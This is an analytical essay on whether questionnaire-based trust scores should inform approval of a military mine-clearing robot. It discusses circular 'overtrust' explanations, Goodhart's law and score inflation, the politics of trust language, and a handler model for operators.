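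*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) gives an example, borrowed from the psychologist John Flach, of the circular reasoning that can result. A crew is said to have lost situation awareness, its grasp of what was happening, because it was complacent, and the evidence that it was complacent is that it lost situation awareness. "Overtrust" can be used the same way. Someone might say that soldiers walked into a lane that still had a mine in it because they overtrusted the robot, then cite their walking into the lane as the evidence of overtrust. Accounts of the Patriot shootdowns risk the same circularity, since no one seems to have measured the crews' trust beforehand.

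In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness against criticism, citing a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that researchers can measure trust through behaviour, body signals and self-report, that trust is distinct from performance, and that claims about it can be shown to be false.

Claims about trust can be tested and shown to be wrong. Muir's prediction that faith in a machine develops last turned out to be wrong, as did the idea that people rely on machines about as much as they say they trust them. However, a researcher whose prediction fails can always blame the questionnaire and easily find another among the more than sixty available. Researchers can prevent this by naming the questionnaire and the expected result in advance.

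The range of measures is less impressive than it sounds, since the estimates from body signals mostly depend on self-reports.

The objection is therefore strong when the accident is the only evidence of the overtrust used to explain it. It is much weaker against a score that researchers collected before the accident, because that score could have come out differently. The colonel can check whether soldiers who scored the robot above 6 rechecked fewer lanes the following week than those who scored it below 5. If they did, the score helped predict behaviour. If both groups rechecked equally often, it may be little more than a label.

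A milder defence is that such concepts are only "operational", meaning that trust is whatever the questionnaire measures and nobody has to claim that it exists in anyone's mind. Dekker calls this defence an ethical cop-out, because researchers and the public still treat the concepts as real causes. For example, 85% of the reports that Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. The colonel is likely to make the same mistake and read 5.6 as a fact about his soldiers. His staff should at least show him the questions the score is based on.

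### Trust as a design goal

In *Trust is Not a Virtue*, the engineer Matthew Bolton argues that trust is too vague and too easy to manipulate to be a design goal. He wants engineers to work directly on performance, safety and usability, which they can do without a trust score. If the robot misses mines in wet clay, they should improve its detector, and if soldiers can't tell why it has stopped, they should improve its display.

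Razin and Alexander, who defend trust measurement, concede that "trust" is such an everyday word that a technical definition may be inappropriate or even impossible. They also describe how technology companies have used trust research to manipulate people, for instance through emotional triggers and gambling-like features that keep them using a product.

Razin and Alexander reply to people who doubt that trust is worth measuring, though they do not name Bolton among them. They argue that neglecting trust has had serious consequences, and besides Patriot, they cite Tesla. In early 2022, Tesla was the company people trusted most to develop safe self-driving cars, but its cars accounted for 91% of crashes related to self-driving. Razin and Alexander think overtrust probably contributed to more than 700 crashes, which were much deadlier than average.

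The Tesla figures are weak evidence for this. A company's share of crashes depends on how many of its cars are on the road, how far people drive them with the automation on, and how fully the company reports crashes. Drivers also tend to use such automation on fast roads, where a crash is more likely to kill someone. And the opinions are those of the general public, not of the drivers who crashed.

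Even if overtrust causes accidents, a trust score might not have prevented them. The Army could have told Patriot crews about the misclassifications in earlier tests and checked whether they caught such errors, without using a questionnaire. Bolton recommends this kind of work on performance and safety.

Rare failures are a better reason to ask people what they think. If none occurs during an exercise, a crew that would have caught a failure and a crew that would have missed it will have identical records. Asking each crew how often it expects the robot to fail, and what it would do, may reveal the difference before anyone is hurt. Staging a failure would be a better test, but some failures are too dangerous or expensive to stage.

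Bolton is right about design goals. A requirement that "operators shall trust the system" gives engineers nothing definite to build, and it gives sellers a reason to persuade people instead of improving the product. A trust score can still help find problems. If it is unexpectedly low, testers can look for a fault in the robot, its display or the training course, which engineers or trainers can then fix.

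### Trust that develops through use

*Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) criticises both the long lists of factors that supposedly influence trust in AI and proposals to "design in" trust. It instead treats trusting as *emergent*, meaning it develops as people and machines work together. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who studies expertise, is a prominent advocate of this view.

A single score can hide how trust has changed over time. Suppose two soldiers give the robot 5.6, but one started at 3 and gained confidence as the robot coped with harder ground, while the other started at 7 and lost confidence each time it missed a mine. Their scores are the same today but may be far apart in a month.

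*Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust too narrowly and should use more naturalistic methods, which study people doing real work. An observer might notice, for example, that the soldiers have quietly agreed that one of them will always follow the robot with a hand-held detector. Their high score would then apply to the robot and the detector together. The colonel needs to know this because he is deciding whether to drop such checks, but he would not learn it from any standard questionnaire.

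Razin and Alexander agree that testing trust is not "one and done". They want testers to give trust time to build and to keep measuring it after a system enters service. Repeated scores would show that the two soldiers' trust was moving in opposite directions, but not the arrangement with the hand-held detector. To find that out, someone has to watch the soldiers or talk to them, as the US Army's researchers did when they lived with a unit for a month. Such work is slow, and trust never stops developing, so the colonel can't wait for it to finish.

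But he can treat the score as temporary. If a third of the unit's soldiers leave each year, only 44% of those who contributed to the 5.6 score will still be there after two years. He might approve the robot for six months and ask for new measurements after the next major software update or serious failure. The objection rules out using one score as a long-term forecast, but a series of dated scores, with some observation to explain them, largely answers it.

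### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Goodhart's Law*, a report from the US research organisation Center for Naval Analyses, Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022) explain that this happens because rewarding people for a measure gives them a reason to manipulate it. Their manipulation can make the system worse even as the measure improves.

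Suppose the Army announces that it will buy the robot only if soldiers give it at least 5.5 on the Jian scale. The current average is 5.0, and the programme's manager has several ways to raise it:

| What the manager does | Why the score rises | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only volunteers | They like new technology | None |
| Holds the exercise in dry sand | Soldiers never see the robot miss a mine | None |
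| Drops the questionnaire's five negative items | Soldiers' doubts no longer count | None |
| Adds a friendly voice and an explanation screen | The robot seems more open and considerate | Little or none |
| Removes the warning about waterlogged ground | Soldiers get fewer reminders of its limits | It becomes more dangerous |

Dropping the negative items can change a trust score a lot. A soldier who answers 6 to all seven positive items and 4 to all five negative ones scores (7 × 6 + 5 × 4)/12, or 5.2, with the negative items included and 6.0 without them.

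Removing the warning does harm. Suppose the robot misses a third of the mines in waterlogged ground, while engineers working by hand miss 5%. In 100 waterlogged lanes with one mine each, engineers who see the warning work by hand and miss about 5 mines, while those who don't see it send the robot, which misses about 33. The trust score could stay high until the first accident.

Rewards can also spoil a score when nobody does anything so reckless. Suppose that a robot's score is simply its quality plus the effect of its maker's efforts at persuasion, and that the two are unrelated. If quality varies between robots with standard deviation q, and persuasion with standard deviation p, the correlation between score and quality is

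q / √(q² + p²).

Suppose a system's score on a trust questionnaire is the sum of its quality and the effect of its maker's persuasion, and that the two vary independently. When nothing depends on the score, most makers put little effort into persuasion. If the standard deviation of persuasion is a third of that of quality, the score's correlation with quality is 0.95, which makes it an excellent guide. Once contracts depend on the score, some makers will spend heavily on persuasion and others will not. If the standard deviation of persuasion rises to twice that of quality, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the questionnaire hasn't changed.

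The Department of Defense quotes Goodhart's law in its guidebook, citing the report by Stumborg and colleagues, in a passage about writing policy that does not mention trust scores. The Department advises officials to specify outcomes, decisions and processes instead of metrics, because people will aim at a numerical threshold or find ways to avoid crossing it. Its example of a better approach is its directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems that select and engage targets, and which needed only minor changes between 2012 and 2023. By the same reasoning, the Army should require someone to review the evidence on soldiers' trust instead of setting a pass mark.

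A defender of trust scores could reply that people can manipulate any measure. For example, the manager could also raise the robot's success rate by burying the test mines in easy ground. This is true, but independent testers can correct the success rate by burying their own mines and counting again. It is harder to correct a trust score that the manager raised through persuasion, because the soldiers' opinions have changed and an honest second survey will find the same high score.

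The Army could instead reward calibration, by checking how close soldiers' estimates of the robot's success rate are to the test results. A friendly voice that made soldiers too optimistic would then count against the manager. But the manager could coach them to recite the right number, so independent testers would have to watch what soldiers do at calibration points the manager doesn't know about. A better target makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. The objection is close to decisive against a score that a contract depends on, but weak against one that nobody gains by raising.

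### What the score leaves out

Some critics worry more about the effects of talking about trust than about how well researchers measure it. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines American, British and Australian military documents on robotics and AI. It argues that the language of trust helps armed forces adopt these technologies by focusing attention more on how to build trustworthy machines than on whom the armed forces will use them against and for what purpose. The argument builds on Maja Zehfuss, who holds that appeals to ethics have helped to legitimise war instead of restraining it.

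The documents often assume that the machines will be trustworthy. The Australian navy, for example, states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". Many documents also use "trustworthy" and "ethical" as if each implied the other, and contrast their own country's scruples with those of its adversaries. The British Ministry of Defence wants to be ethical and to "be seen to be ethical", which suggests that reputation is part of the aim.

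This is good evidence about how armed forces write, but *Trusting technology to wage war* acknowledges that it does not show how such language affects policy or practice. It also concentrates on documents that use the language of trust, particularly together with ethics, so it is unsurprising that the two often appear together. Some of the documents do address responsibility. The British Army, for instance, makes commanders "wholly accountable" for robotic and autonomous systems.

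A narrower version of the criticism is harder to dismiss, because the soldiers could give the robot a trust score of 5.6 whether it was clearing a road for refugees or for an attack on a town. Testers can fairly reply that legislatures and commanders, not testers, have authority over whom the army fights. That division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody does decide. The colonel's approval should therefore state what the robot is for and who authorised that use, and he should not treat a high score as an answer to either question.

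Trust scores could also affect who gets the blame when something goes wrong. Dekker describes a prosecutor who accused an operator of criminal negligence for having "lost situation awareness" before an accident that killed two people. A coroner found that the crew of an American jet had lost situational awareness when they bombed the wrong place in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers. After an accident, anyone can point to something the people involved did not know, and calling this a loss of situation awareness makes it sound like a personal failing. Dekker is writing about situation awareness and complacency, but he extends the warning to any concept that researchers introduce.

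Suppose an engineer gives the robot a trust score of 6.5 and it later misses a mine that kills someone. A lawyer could cite her score as proof that she trusted the robot too much, even if the army had taught her to trust it and the manufacturer had concealed its weakness. To prevent this, researchers could keep individual answers confidential and give the colonel only group results. The army should also decide who will answer for the robot's errors before it enters service.

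### Handlers instead of users

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks the usual picture of the people who work with such machines is mistaken. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that someone in charge of an opaque autonomous system is not a "user", as of a hammer, and should not expect it to behave like a human colleague. The person is more like the handler of a combat dog. Roff and Danks had also proposed specialist handlers, but Wood describes the job in more detail:

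- During the machine's training, handlers learn what data it is trained on, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it.
- In the field, they judge when it is safe and lawful to let the machine act, and they are responsible for what it does.
- After a mission, they help technicians find out what went wrong, and have a say in any retraining.

Wood's proposal keeps human-machine teams. Wood wants handlers to see the machine as a teammate, whether or not it is really an agent, but one that ranks clearly below a human.

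Wood objects to rating systems on a single scale of trustworthiness. One weapon might hit enemy vehicles very reliably but fire regardless of civilians nearby, while another hits fewer because it does not fire when civilians are at risk. If soldiers gave the first weapon 6.5 for capability and 3.5 for ethics, and the second 5 for both, each would average 5.0, which would hide the most important difference between them. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers may distrust a lethal drone that soldiers in a conventional war trust highly. These are sound reasons to report separate scores, as some questionnaires already do, and to state the mission they apply to, but not to stop measuring trust.

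Wood expects handlers to develop a feel for when a machine is about to go wrong, much as experienced pilots and tank commanders do. In combat, relying on that feel could be faster than reading an explanation on a screen. But familiarity may increase trust more than it improves judgement. Wood suggests that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animals will do. A handler with the same weakness would trust the machine too much.

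Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs also fails in some ways. Machines can share software and be networked, so one fault can affect many of them. If each of 200 dogs independently ignores a command 1% of the time, about two will ignore it on any one occasion. If 200 robots run the same software, they might all fail when they meet a new type of mine, and a handler who had spent months with one of them might have no warning.

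Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As one remedy, Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can move to a new machine if the old one is destroyed.

Wood offers the proposal as a sketch and leaves the testing and much of the detail to later research. An army could train some engineers as handlers, give others the same number of hours of ordinary training, and compare the two groups' choices at calibration points, including some on unfamiliar ground. To test whether handlers develop a feel for the machine, researchers could ask them to press a button whenever they expect the robot to fail, then compare the presses with its failures. The handler model is a plausible way to improve people's judgement, but nobody can tell whether it works without measuring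 how well people's trust matches the machine's performance.

### When a trust score should count

The colonel should look at the robot's test results first, because the score means different things depending on what they show:

| Test results for this use | Trust score | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Good | High | Approve the robot for the tested conditions, after checking that soldiers know where those conditions end |
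| Good | Low | Find out why, since soldiers may have noticed a fault that the tests missed |
| Poor | High | Refuse, and warn the soldiers who already use it |
| Poor | Low | Refuse |
| Missing | High or low | Test the robot first |

A low score can delay an approval or lead the colonel to attach conditions to it, such as more training or continued manual checks, but a high score never turns a refusal into an approval.

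Even this limited role requires a score that he can interpret. It may inform his decision if:

1. The soldiers who answered are similar to those who will use the robot. They have used the current software for the same kind of task, and have seen it fail as well as succeed.
2. An independent team collected the answers, and nobody's contract or promotion depended on them.
3. His staff can show him the questions, the date, the number of soldiers and the separate results for competence, understanding and purpose.
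4. The soldiers also estimated the robot's success rate in particular conditions, and testers watched what they did at calibration points.
5. Someone will repeat the measurements after major updates, serious failures and changes of crew.

If only some of these conditions hold, the score may still help in choosing questions to ask the soldiers, but it should not affect the approval.

Even if the score is a good measure of trust, the colonel should not use it as a pass mark, to rank systems that soldiers rated on different questionnaires, or to decide which individuals are fit to operate the robot. After an accident, investigators should not treat a high score as proof that overtrust caused it. No trust score can settle whom an army may use a weapon against, or who is responsible if the weapon kills the wrong person.
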